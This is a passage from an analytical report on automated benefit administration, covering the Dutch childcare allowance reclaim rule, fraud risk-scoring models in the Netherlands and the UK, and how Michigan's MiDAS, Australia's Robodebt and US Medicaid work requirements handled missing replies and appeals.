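Michigan billed people for five times the benefits it reclaimed, but only after a finding of fraud. The Dutch rule required no accusation, and it took 20 times as much from Noor as a proportional rule would have.

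### Seven years of warnings

As early as October 2012, the head of the Dutch tax authority warned Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, that parents in the De Appelbloesem case would owe sums close to a normal annual salary. Weekers preferred to charge them only the contributions they had not paid, and on 17 December he approved a plan to do so. Two days later the Council of State upheld a full reclaim in a similar case. His officials then advised him that the law left no alternative, and he dropped the plan.

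Under the same ruling, a parent could keep the allowance if the childminder returned the contribution as a gift under a gift agreement. A parent who paid 2,000 and received it back as a gift could therefore keep the whole allowance, while a parent who was never charged the 2,000 lost the whole allowance, although both had spent the same. Officials called the gift route a "leak" in the rules, but Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, left the law as it was.

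In August 2013, officials at Weekers's ministry called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents who had trusted advertisements for free childcare. In late 2014, tax officials proposed reclaiming only the contribution that parents had not paid. Eric Wiebes, Weekers's successor, supported the idea, but officials at the social affairs ministry did not, and it lapsed in 2015. The tax authority said the law would have to change first, but the ministry responsible for the law saw no need to change it.

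The National Ombudsman's August 2017 report on 232 families in the CAF 11 case recommended apologies and compensation. The government treated the case as isolated. In 2018 the social affairs ministry promised to explore proportional awards, but the work never got going.

In April 2019 the Council of State considered the case of a parent who had paid €11,775.56 of a €11,891 bill, a shortfall of €115.44 or about 1 per cent. It ruled that the authority could not treat the costs as unpaid. On 23 October 2019 it abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two judgments. It ruled in one that the authority could award an allowance for the costs a parent had actually paid, and in the other that the authority could reduce or drop a reclaim.

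The second judgment (reproduced with a commentary in Drahmann and Jongkind, 2020) concerned a mother of five on a minimum income. The authority had demanded €34,566 from her after she failed to answer its requests for information. The advances had gone to the bank account of a childminding agency, and a court had convicted two people connected with the agency of crimes involving false applications, including hers. By her uncontested account, hardly any childcare had taken place, so a rule that set the benefit in proportion to the costs paid would have helped her little. She needed a power to set aside the reclaim itself. The court found it disproportionate to demand the full sum from a victim of the fraud and ordered a new decision.

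In December the Minister van Financiën's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019) put the first judgment into practice. In its example, which is much like Noor's, a parent with a bill of €10,000 and an allowance of €9,000 who has paid €9,500 must repay €450. Payments made before 1 March of the following year count as on time, and later ones can count under a written payment arrangement. Parents who miss the deadline now lose the allowance only in proportion to the amount they didn't pay on time.

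People can still ask to repay less than the calculated amount. Stimulansz's *Handreiking verzachten keteneffecten* (2025), a guide to softening the knock-on effects of such decisions, lists filing an objection that requests a reduction as one of the available routes. But the courts have not applied the principle of proportionality everywhere. Drahmann and Jongkind (2021) point out that the childcare statute contains other mandatory rules, which judges will not test for proportionality unless the legislature expressly allows it.

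### Who could have changed the rule

The Council of State reversed itself without any change in the statute, which is strong evidence that the wording never required the harshest result. Legal scholars disagree about whether the tax authority could have brought about the change sooner. Marseille told the inquiry that the courts would have accepted a proportional policy from the authority. Zijlstra thought this possible but unlikely. Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, argued that the authority should have acted before the courts did, because it was better placed to judge the Ombudsman's warnings.

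Scheltema's argument is persuasive for 2009, when the State Advocate had offered a lawful alternative and the Council of State had not yet ruled on the question. After the rulings, a milder policy would have required the authority to depart from an interpretation it had asked the court to confirm. Parliament could have amended the statute at any time.

Software had a smaller part in this than some accounts suggest. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as frauds. The algorithm selected applications for staff to check by hand, but the all-or-nothing rule determined the size of the debts. A program with perfect data would still have applied that rule to Noor, comparing 9,500 with 10,000, setting her allowance at zero and issuing a demand for 8,000.

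Until 2011 the authority's computer system could verify claims only after the award, sometimes five years later, when it was too late to pay a missing invoice. If childcare providers had reported payments every month, a program could have alerted Noor to the missing 500 while she still had time to pay it.

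## Risk scores that choose whom to check

Noor could lose her 8,000 only if somebody checked her payments. Agencies with hundreds of thousands of claims can't check them all, so some check only those with the highest risk scores.

### From a score to a check

An invented agency trains a model on old childcare claims that its staff have already checked. The model uses three traits: whether a parent moved house in the past year (*m*), claims unusually many hours of care (*h*) or runs a business (*b*). Each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The training program finds the weights that best fit the old outcomes:

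*z* = −3 + 1.0 × *m* + 0.8 × *h* + 0.7 × *b*

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The second line turns *z* into a number between 0 and 1. A parent with none of the traits scores 0.05, and a parent with all three scores 0.38. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, 62 per cent of claims like the second parent's contain no error. None of the three traits is a mistake, and the parent can't lower the score by filling in the form more carefully.

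Suppose the agency has 100,000 claims and enough staff to check 2,000. Staff check the 2,000 claims with the highest scores, so their capacity sets the cutoff, say at 0.20. If 30 per cent of the flagged claims contain errors, staff find those 600 claims and check 1,400 people without cause.

Whether that is a good result depends on the comparison. If 5 per cent of all claims contain an error, checking 2,000 at random would find about 100 errors, so the model finds six times as many. But it misses 4,400 of the 5,000 errors and flags 1,400 claims that have none. That makes it wrong about 5,800 claims, or 94.2 per cent accurate, while a program that flagged nobody would be 95 per cent accurate.

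If the agency hires enough staff for another 2,000 checks, it lowers the cutoff, and 2,000 more people face a check although nothing about their claims has changed. These claims have lower scores, so a smaller share of the flags will be correct. If that share is 15 per cent, the extra checks would find 300 errors and needlessly bother 1,700 people.

### When equally accurate models disagree

A second team at the agency trains the same kind of model on a slightly different sample of old claims. Its model gives moving house a weight of 0.8 and many hours a weight of 1.0, the reverse of the first model's weights. Both models use a cutoff of 0.20.

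| Parent's traits | Score from first model | Score from second model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Moved, many hours | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Moved, runs a business | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Many hours, runs a business | 0.18 | 0.21 |

If the last two groups are the same size and contain the same number of errors, the two models are equally accurate. Yet a parent who moved house and runs a business faces a check under the first model but not the second. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. Models that differ only slightly disagree mainly about claims near the cutoff, because a small change in the weights can't move a score of 0.38 below 0.20.

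Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a "conflict ratio" to measure how much comparably accurate models disagree about a person. The ratio is the share of those models that are in the minority. If 60 of 200 models flag a claim and 140 do not, the ratio is 0.3. The maximum is 0.5, when the models split evenly. An agency could define a referral band of cases with high ratios, for which it would not rely on the score.

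The researchers generated artificial data in which half of the cases were impossible to classify better than by guessing. When they trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 examples, the models behaved similarly even on those cases, which hid the guesswork. Training each model on fresh data revealed it, and training 200 models on random resamples of the original data revealed much of it. An agency that only reruns its training program on the same file will therefore underestimate how much a claimant's result depends on which old cases happened to be in the file. But the experiment counted any model within ten percentage points of the best as comparable, and the best was right about 78 per cent of the time. Few agencies would treat a model that is right 68 per cent of the time as its equal, so the models they would seriously consider probably disagree less.

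Some evidence suggests that the problem can be mild. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined a system that has scored prisoners' risk of reoffending for more than 15 years. Similarly accurate models agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. The paper recommends giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of these models produces. That would work for a benefit agency with a fixed cutoff score, but if the cutoff depends on how many claimants staff can check, lowering one claimant's score only moves someone else into the top 2,000.

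In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider decisions where places are limited, such as when ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places. There are 60 ways to choose four qualified people and one unqualified person, all equally good by that count, but two models produce only two of them. Jain and colleagues don't think using one good model is arbitrary, since it serves the decision-maker's purpose, but they think it can still be unfair, for example when the same model is used at scale. This seems right for benefit checks. One check without cause is a nuisance, but a claimant whose traits don't change may get one every year. Jain and colleagues mention a lottery weighted by the scores as an alternative, which would at least spread the burden among people with nearly the same scores.

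### The Dutch risk classification model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority ran a risk model every month, shortly before it paid out housing benefit and childcare allowance. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones on indicators with varying weights, and staff checked those with the highest scores. New applicants selected for a check got no money until it was over, while people who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount. The agency's own December 2024 study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, gives this account and stresses that employees, not the model, decided whether a person was entitled.

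The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare. Staff then reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. That percentage reflects how strictly staff judged the claims as well as how well the model chose them, because under the all-or-nothing rule staff could stop childcare benefit entirely over a small gap in the papers. It would measure the model's precision only if every reduction had corrected a real error.

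In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority. The tax authority shut the model down that month because it breached data protection law. Removing nationality would not have been enough, because an April 2022 analysis found that another indicator, "leeftijd-BSN" (age and citizen service number), also had a discriminatory effect. It also found that the people selected for checks were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. The indicator probably had a discriminatory effect because people born in the Netherlands get the number as babies and immigrants get it on arrival, so it can partly reveal who immigrated.

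This model appears to have been less central to the childcare affair than many accounts claim. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, states that an algorithm "played a leading role" in it. Nearly 44,000 victims of the affair had been recognised by the end of 2025, but only about 5,500 recognised victims were among the more than 80,000 people the model selected. The two counts are from different dates, but most victims evidently came under scrutiny in some other way, such as through checks on all the customers of a suspect childcare provider.

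The 5,500 can also mislead in the other direction, because most of the selected applications were for housing benefit, and the recovery operation compensates people for what happened with their childcare allowance. A check was dangerous for a parent whichever method had led to it. In the agency's 2024 sample, 146 of 500 childcare applicants selected by the model were recognised victims, as were 145 of 500 selected by a simpler method that picked people with large allowances. The samples did not represent all selected applicants, and these counts leave out a further group chosen because they were victims.

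### Did the model lead to harsher treatment?

The 2024 study examined whether staff treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. Agency employees who had never worked on the model's cases went through 2,400 files and recorded each step without judging it. The model had selected half of the cases, and the other half came from other checks. Each half included 600 files for each of two benefits. Two outside professors reviewed the design and the results.

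The comparison group for childcare was people with large allowances. For housing benefit, it was people whom an official had marked for manual checks after an earlier check. The housing benefit group proved unsuitable because staff had often just seen these people's papers, so they sent a letter asking for information to only 12 of the 600, compared with 423 of the 600 in the model group.

The agency found no sign that staff had been harsher when the model had selected a file. Staff telephoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of the 1,200 files the model selected and in 83 of the 1,200 comparison files, and they passed only six of the 2,400 files to fraud teams. The main difference was a mark called "afwijkend behandelen" (deviating treatment), which sent every later change or application to a manual check. Staff added it to 39 per cent of the childcare files the model selected and 31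 per cent of the comparison files. The gap was much wider among parents whose allowance staff had stopped, at 91 of 100 against 51 of 100. The mark rarely led to new demands for evidence, but a gap that large is hard to reconcile with equal treatment.

The sample also cannot show whether the model's selections led to worse outcomes more often. The agency drew equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as a stop, a large reduction or an increase, so both groups contained the same number of stopped benefits. The study did not assess whether the model was right to select anyone, or compare labels of malice or gross negligence, which staff had attached to 3,085 (nearly 12 per cent) of the 26,054 childcare applications the model selected.

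The remaining finding is fairly narrow. Most steps of a check were similar however the agency had chosen the applicant. The other checks were hardly lenient, and the agency has since acknowledged institutional bias and an overly strict application of the law. The model did harm mainly by deciding who would be checked, and it selected non-Dutch people first.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

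Cities have used similar scores for social assistance. Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*, a project page about the system. The city told journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

Amsterdam tried to do better with a model called Smart Check, which would replace the caseworker who chooses which new applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and number of registered addresses. As precautions, the city left out gender, nationality and age, chose a type of model whose reasoning its staff could follow, and consulted welfare recipients,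 who wanted the project stopped.

The first version was still biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives its results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
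| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and for Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that officials judged about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When those rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy all four measures at once. The rates may reflect bias, because they depend on what officials thought deserved investigation.

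Amsterdam chose the second measure, which shows how much of the burden of pointless investigations each group bears. It then adjusted the weights of past cases in training until Western and non-Western applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. This widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. Part of the reversal may be chance, since a sample of 1,600 applications includes fairly few wrongly flagged people in each group. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

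A simpler explanation for the excess of flags is that more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city investigated anyone who scored above 0.56. If exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation and the true rate in practice was 7 per cent, an applicant just above that cutoff had roughly a one in eleven chance of deserving an investigation. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. Correcting for the lower rate multiplies the odds by 0.07 / 0.93, which gives 0.096, a probability of about 9 per cent. On the same assumptions, the cutoff would have had to be about 0.94 for an applicant just above it to have a 56 per cent chance of deserving an investigation. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cutoff was too low, but points out that this does not explain the new bias and that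 a higher cutoff would not have removed it.

Amsterdam's decision to stop using the model was defensible, because the model was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to check and the city could not rule out that it discriminated. But the city went back to caseworkers, who, according to its own tests, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A data scientist who had worked on the project told Pulitzer Center that this, too, was a decision in favour of a biased process. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied.

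Such models are usually trained on data from people somebody already suspected. An agency that checks only high scores never learns how many errors it would have found among the rest. For a newer Dutch housing benefit model, the Ministerie van Financiën planned to give staff 372 claims a month for seven months, and noted that a test for bias also needs a random sample. Random sampling means checking some people whose claims gave no cause for it, but without it the agency can't tell whether its model misses errors in one group while flagging them in another.

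### The British models

Since 2021 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a learned model to flag requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums that support people until their first regular payment. Staff then approve or refuse each flagged request. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone.

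The department's own analysis found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and that staff refused the same share of flagged requests in both groups. This is equal treatment by the last measure in Amsterdam's table but not by Amsterdam's chosen measure, because if the same share of flags is right in both groups, the group flagged more often is also wrongly flagged more often. Claimants aged 35 and over were worse off by both measures, because the model flagged them more often and was right less often when it did. The department promised to retrain the model.

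In November 2026 the department was testing another AI model, to choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether an existing claim is correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department said staff will make all decisions, and that researchers warned some claimants could be at a disadvantage. A month earlier, a member of parliament had asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, how many referrals had proved right, and how the results differed between groups. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these numbers but said the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement can be true while models choose whom staff check, because a case review is formally a check on accuracy rather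 than a fraud investigation, and the advances model refers requests to an employee.

The reviews affect far more people than the advances model. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to go through one in the coming years. The department has assumed that about 30 per cent of reviewed claims will be incorrect, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. At that rate, about 700,000 of every million reviews would be of correct claims. A good model could reduce that number, but the Amsterdam pilot suggests that a model can also increase it.

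How much a wrong flag matters depends on what the check demands of the claimant. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study of US food assistance, considers brief checks that an experienced employee makes before the first payment or a renewal. Errors go back to the original caseworker for correction, so the agency doesn't have to reclaim money later. The study compares choosing cases by a general risk score with choosing those in which an AI tool has flagged a specific possible error. Whatever the two methods cost, the second has an advantage for claimants because it can narrow the check. If the tool flags a mismatch in earned income, the reviewer can look at the payslip and leave the rest of the file alone, but a reviewer can't tell from a score of 0.38 what might be wrong.

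## Requests for proof and missing replies

Staff who check a flagged claim often find that a payslip, a contract or a signature is missing. They can ask the claimant for it, but some claimants never reply, and the agency still has to decide whether to pay.

### Five defaults for a missing fact

Suppose Ana's employer sends no payroll figure for April, so the income field in her record is empty. The software can't compare an empty field with a limit of 2,000, so somebody has to choose a default, the result that applies until the figure arrives.

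| Default | What Ana gets | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 400, on the assumption that she qualifies | The agency if she earned too much, unless it later reclaims the money |
| Hold | Nothing until the figure arrives | Ana if she is eligible, for as long as the delay lasts |
| Ask again | 400 or nothing while the agency waits | The agency if it pays meanwhile, Ana if it doesn't |
| Search other records | An answer based on what the employer or another office supplies | The agency bears the cost of the search, Ana any mistake in the other record |
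| Refuse | Nothing | Ana if she is eligible |

Agencies often withhold some payments and continue others while they wait for proof. During one check, for example, the Dutch tax authority withheld payments from new applicants but kept paying people with existing claims. An agency can also estimate the missing information, as Robodebt and MiDAS did by averaging income.

The choice between paying and refusing depends on how many people with an empty field are eligible. Call that share *q*, and suppose that wrongly refusing a sum does *k* times as much harm as wrongly paying it. The harm from paying everyone is then proportional to 1 − *q*, and the harm from refusing everyone to *k* × *q*. Refusing does less harm only if

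*q* < 1 / (1 + *k*)

If wrongful payments and wrongful denials are equally harmful, refusing claimants who haven't replied is better than paying them when fewer than half are eligible. If a wrongful denial is three times as harmful, refusing is better only when fewer than a quarter are eligible. Suppose 1,000 claimants leave a field empty, and 700 of them are eligible for a benefit of 400 a month. Paying them all overpays 120,000 a month, and refusing them all wrongly denies 280,000. If a reminder brought answers from half of the eligible people, refusing the rest would wrongly deny 140,000. However, an agency rarely knows what share of the people who haven't replied are eligible.

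### MiDAS's questionnaires

Michigan treated a missing reply as fraud by default. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process. When MiDAS found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a claim, it automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used the post. If they did not answer in time, the agency's "logic trees" (branching rules) led to a finding that they had knowingly misled it.

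Claimants who replied were also found to have committed intentional fraud if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program had no means of judging intent. Staff sometimes made the decision instead, but they applied the same logic trees.

One yes-or-no question on the form was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. According to an earlier ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the form did not include the agency's reasons for suspicion. A truthful "no" would not correct a case of income spreading. To do that, a claimant would have to know that the computer had moved wages into weeks without work.

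CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to tell claimants that the form concerned fraud, why the agency thought it had overpaid them and how much they might owe. It also recommended removing some innocent answers from the form, such as that the overpayment was a mistake, and changing a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. The agency's new form, number 1713, had none of the clearer wording. The old form had given the facts of the case and warned that not replying would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did neither.

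Some of these cases also began with a missing reply from an employer. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS used income spreading when an employer did not itemise wages by week as the agency had asked. So if neither the employer nor the claimant replied, the agency could find fraud without knowing what the claimant had earned in any week. Khadija Cole's notice listed her wages as $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay $18,824 in penalties. Cole said she had never received a questionnaire, but she admitted fraud in a 2017 settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't prove the accusation was false.

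Other claimants had ordinary reasons for not replying. Hyon Pak answered three questionnaires in 2012 and ignored two more because he thought they were duplicates. Michelle Davison told the agency her new address in December 2014, but it did not resend the questionnaire it had sent to her old one. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming in 2013 and sometimes deleted the agency's emails. In 2015 the agency billed her for $35,475, based on the two amounts in the ruling. The agency later reversed its findings against Pak, and Davison won an appeal.

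Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against these logic trees because a fraud finding needed substantial evidence. In 2021 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the agency's forms "almost completely devoid of substantive notice". On appeal in 2023, judges pointed out that claimants could add a statement and evidence to the questionnaire. However, a statement helps only if claimants know what they have to explain and somebody reads it.

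### Robodebt and the search for old payslips

Australian officials used to search other records when a recipient's income didn't match the tax data. Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that data matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk and could use legal powers to get wage details from employers. Under Robodebt, the department expected to review about 783,000 cases in 2016–17. It saved work by no longer using those powers and leaving recipients to find these details themselves. If they didn't respond, or left some fortnights blank, the system filled the gaps with averaged income.

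This shifted the burden of proof to recipients. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the letters as inviting recipients to rebut an inference that they had under-reported income. According to a royal commission passage reproduced on Self-Employed Australia's website, the "first and major difference" from earlier practice was that officials could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed.

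The inference was hard to rebut because the tax office expected people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years, but Robodebt went back to 2010–11. Glenn investigated complaints from people who eventually got their debts recalculated, including these five.

| Complainant | First debt | Recalculated debt | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 | Letters went to an online account she had set up for health insurance |
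| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 | Letters went to her parents' address while she was overseas |
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 | She had payslips but couldn't work out how to enter the figures |
| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 | He confirmed the annual total because it was correct |
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 | Her former employer had changed owners, and she couldn't get payslips |

Together, the five debts fell from $16,211 to $1,210. People with wrong debts had the most reason to complain, so we can infer little from that fall about Robodebt debts in general. The last column is more informative. Mr S replied on time, but his reply produced a false debt because he didn't know that the department would average his annual income if he confirmed it. Ms H asked whether the department could contact her former employer and learned that this was her responsibility.

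In the department's defence, Glenn also reported that it had reduced its demands for documents, and he found that the system could calculate debts accurately if people entered the right income. About 20 per cent of people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing after explaining the discrepancy, a similar share to that under the old manual process. Glenn objected to calling this an error rate because he thought it reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy.

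He was right about that, but the figure doesn't show that the other 80 per cent owed money, since they included people who had never replied. If only half of the recipients had replied, for example, 20 per cent of all recipients would be 40 per cent of those who replied. The comparison with the manual process is also weaker than it looks, because before Robodebt an officer could ask the employer when a recipient had no explanation, whereas under Robodebt the averaged figure became the debt.

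Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, told LSJ that if a government requires disadvantaged people to disprove something, many won't be able to. The department could have predicted this, because it had more power than any recipient to obtain wage records.

### Few reminders in the Dutch files

The Dutch tax authority also asked parents for documents. Its 2024 file study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, counted the responses, again using parents with large allowances as the comparison group.

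| Childcare files | Selected by the risk model | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 600 | 600 |
| Staff sent a request for information | 448 | 499 |
| Parent replied in full | 188 | 219 |
| No reply or an incomplete one | 221 | 197 |
| Other, such as a telephone call | 39 | 83 |
| Staff sent a reminder after no reply or an incomplete one | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |

The law required staff to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before they stopped a benefit. In most of these cases, they sent no reminder. In some work processes, the authority stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder, which made the new deadline useless to a parent who depended on the money.

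The employees who reviewed the files judged that 441 of the 448 letters in the model group clearly stated what the parent had to send. On that evidence, vague letters don't explain the missing replies, although parents might have found the letters harder to follow than the employees did. The study also groups parents who never answered with parents who sent most of what staff had asked for. Both could lose the whole allowance, but a parent missing one document might have kept it after a reminder that named the document.

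The study sampled files by outcome, so 221 out of 448 is not an estimate of how often parents in general failed to reply in full.

### Health insurance that depends on proof of work

People can also lose their health insurance over missing proof. In 2018 Arkansas became the first US state to make Medicaid coverage for some adults conditional on 80 hours a month of work or similar activities, which they had to report online. According to GoodRx's *Medicaid Work Requirements*, about 18,000 people had lost coverage by the time a federal judge stopped the programme in 2019, and they later got it back.

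A work requirement of this kind tests whether people complete the paperwork as well as whether they work 80 hours. Someone who works 100 hours and reports none of them is in the same position as someone who hasn't worked at all. The figure of 18,000 therefore doesn't separate people who worked too little from those who worked enough or were exempt but hadn't shown it. The later restoration of coverage doesn't separate them either, because it followed a court ruling on the whole programme, not a review of each person's hours.

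A national Medicaid work requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* that it covers 43 states and the District of Columbia. It applies mainly to adults who qualify through the expansion of Medicaid to people with incomes up to 138 per cent of the poverty level. They must show 80 hours a month of work, training or school, according to Open Minds' *States Project Systemic Challenges To Implement Infrastructure Supporting Upcoming Medicaid Work Requirements*.

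The law also lets people qualify by income instead of hours, and it averages the income of seasonal workers. Here averaging helps the claimant, because a fruit picker who earns most of a year's income in the summer would otherwise fail the income test every winter.

Most states plan to check compliance every six months, when coverage comes up for renewal, according to AJMC's *Survey Reveals State Plans for Work Requirement Implementation in Medicaid* (2026). A person who always works enough and has a 95 per cent chance of proving it at each check would have about a one in four chance of failing at least one of the six checks in three years.

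States can lower that risk by searching other records before they ask for papers. KFF found that fifteen states use verified income data from food assistance to enrol people in Medicaid or renew their coverage, and the same data can confirm that somebody works enough or is exempt. These checks work best for employees with regular wages. Someone too ill to work has no wages to find and may have to prove the illness. Federal rules let states take people's word for this in the first year, but the Associated Press' *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026) reported in September that at least six states want documents immediately. A person without coverage may be unable to afford the doctor's visit that would provide the proof.

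KFF Health News reported in *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements* that, in the spring, state officials preparing for Medicaid work requirements were still unsure which illnesses would exempt people and how to automate the checks, and that a handful of states were using AI. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that campaigns for people on low incomes, warned in *States Need More Time to Prepare for Medicaid Work Requirement* that states would not have enough time to test their systems or train staff. Nebraska nonetheless started its work requirement on 1 May 2026.

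ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reported on 30 November that the federal government was giving states six extra months before they have to remove people for not working. A state that uses all six months will not refuse or end coverage for non-compliance until July 2027, so until then it will in effect cover people whose proof is missing. That would be a good time to find out why people don't respond. Because the grace period is optional, however, people with the same missing papers may keep their coverage in one state and lose it in another.

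### Why people do not reply

Agencies need evidence from claimants, who usually know more about their own work and household than any database contains. If an agency paid whenever a document was missing, people over the limit would benefit from ignoring its letters. Refusing claims after a missed deadline gives eligible people a reason to answer. Some people stay silent because they know they are not entitled, and others have made a mistake. Kristen Mendyk, another claimant in the Michigan case, never answered her questionnaires and later conceded that she had reported the wrong wages, though not on purpose.

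A missing reply is strong evidence of ineligibility only if ineligible people are much less likely to reply than eligible people. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who are sent a letter are eligible, and that 40 per cent of eligible people and 60 per cent of ineligible people don't reply. Out of 1,000 people, 280 eligible and 180 ineligible people don't reply, so 61 per cent of this group are still eligible. If half of the letters also go to old addresses, the share rises to 67 per cent, close to the original 70 per cent.

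A missing reply is the weakest evidence of wrongdoing when the check concerns an old claim. Ana has a strong reason to open a letter if next month's 400 depends on it. Cahoo had no current benefit to lose when her questionnaire arrived, and she may not have expected anything important from an agency she no longer dealt with. MiDAS and Robodebt both sent many of their requests to former claimants.

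Reversals on appeal can't easily separate the two explanations. In the Dutch model group, 46 of the 67 parents who objected or asked for a review succeeded, but these parents had chosen to contest the decision, and the count includes parents who had replied in full. Michigan's widely quoted error rate of 93 per cent is no more useful here, because lawyers for the claimants conceded in 2019 that they had taken it from news articles and that the state had never produced the audit supposedly behind it.

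A more direct method is to pick people at random from those who did not reply and find out the facts without their help. Glenn recommended that the department test a sizeable sample of Robodebt debts, including those of people who had not responded. Staff could have asked employers for these people's fortnightly wages, as they eventually did for Amato. They could also have used old addresses and returned letters to count how many people had probably never received the request. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended recording on a person's file any circumstances likely to affect their ability to respond to a check, which would help staff recognise illness or homelessness as a possible reason for not replying.

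An agency could also send reminders to a random half of the people who miss a deadline. Suppose 25 per cent of those sent a reminder then reply and prove eligible, compared with 5 per cent of the others. The reminder would have prevented a wrongful denial for 20 in every 100 people who were sent it. The number of eligible people in the group could be much higher, since some of them would ignore the reminder too.

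## Notices and appeals

A parent who never answered a request for proof can still object once the decision arrives. But an objection or appeal corrects an error only if several steps succeed. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. The notice reaches 80 per cent of them, half of those realise the decision is wrong, and 40 per cent of those appeal before the deadline. In three quarters of the appeals, the reviewer has the information to find the error and the power to correct it. Reviewers then correct 120 decisions, and 880 stay wrong. Perfect reviewers would correct only 160, because the other 840 people never appealed.

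### Thirty days in Michigan

In Michigan, people had 30 days to protest a fraud finding by MiDAS before it became final. Those who protested could then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts.

Many people never appealed because they didn't know about the finding against them. The dissenting judge in the 2023 appeal from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that each person was due three letters in separate envelopes, and that none of the letters mentioned the others. Thousands came back undelivered and nobody followed them up, while many others never left the agency. The letters gave a telephone number for questions, but state auditors found that staff left more than 90 per cent of calls to it unanswered. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*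 (2017), the auditors also concluded that poor notice in 2014 prevented people from appealing on time.

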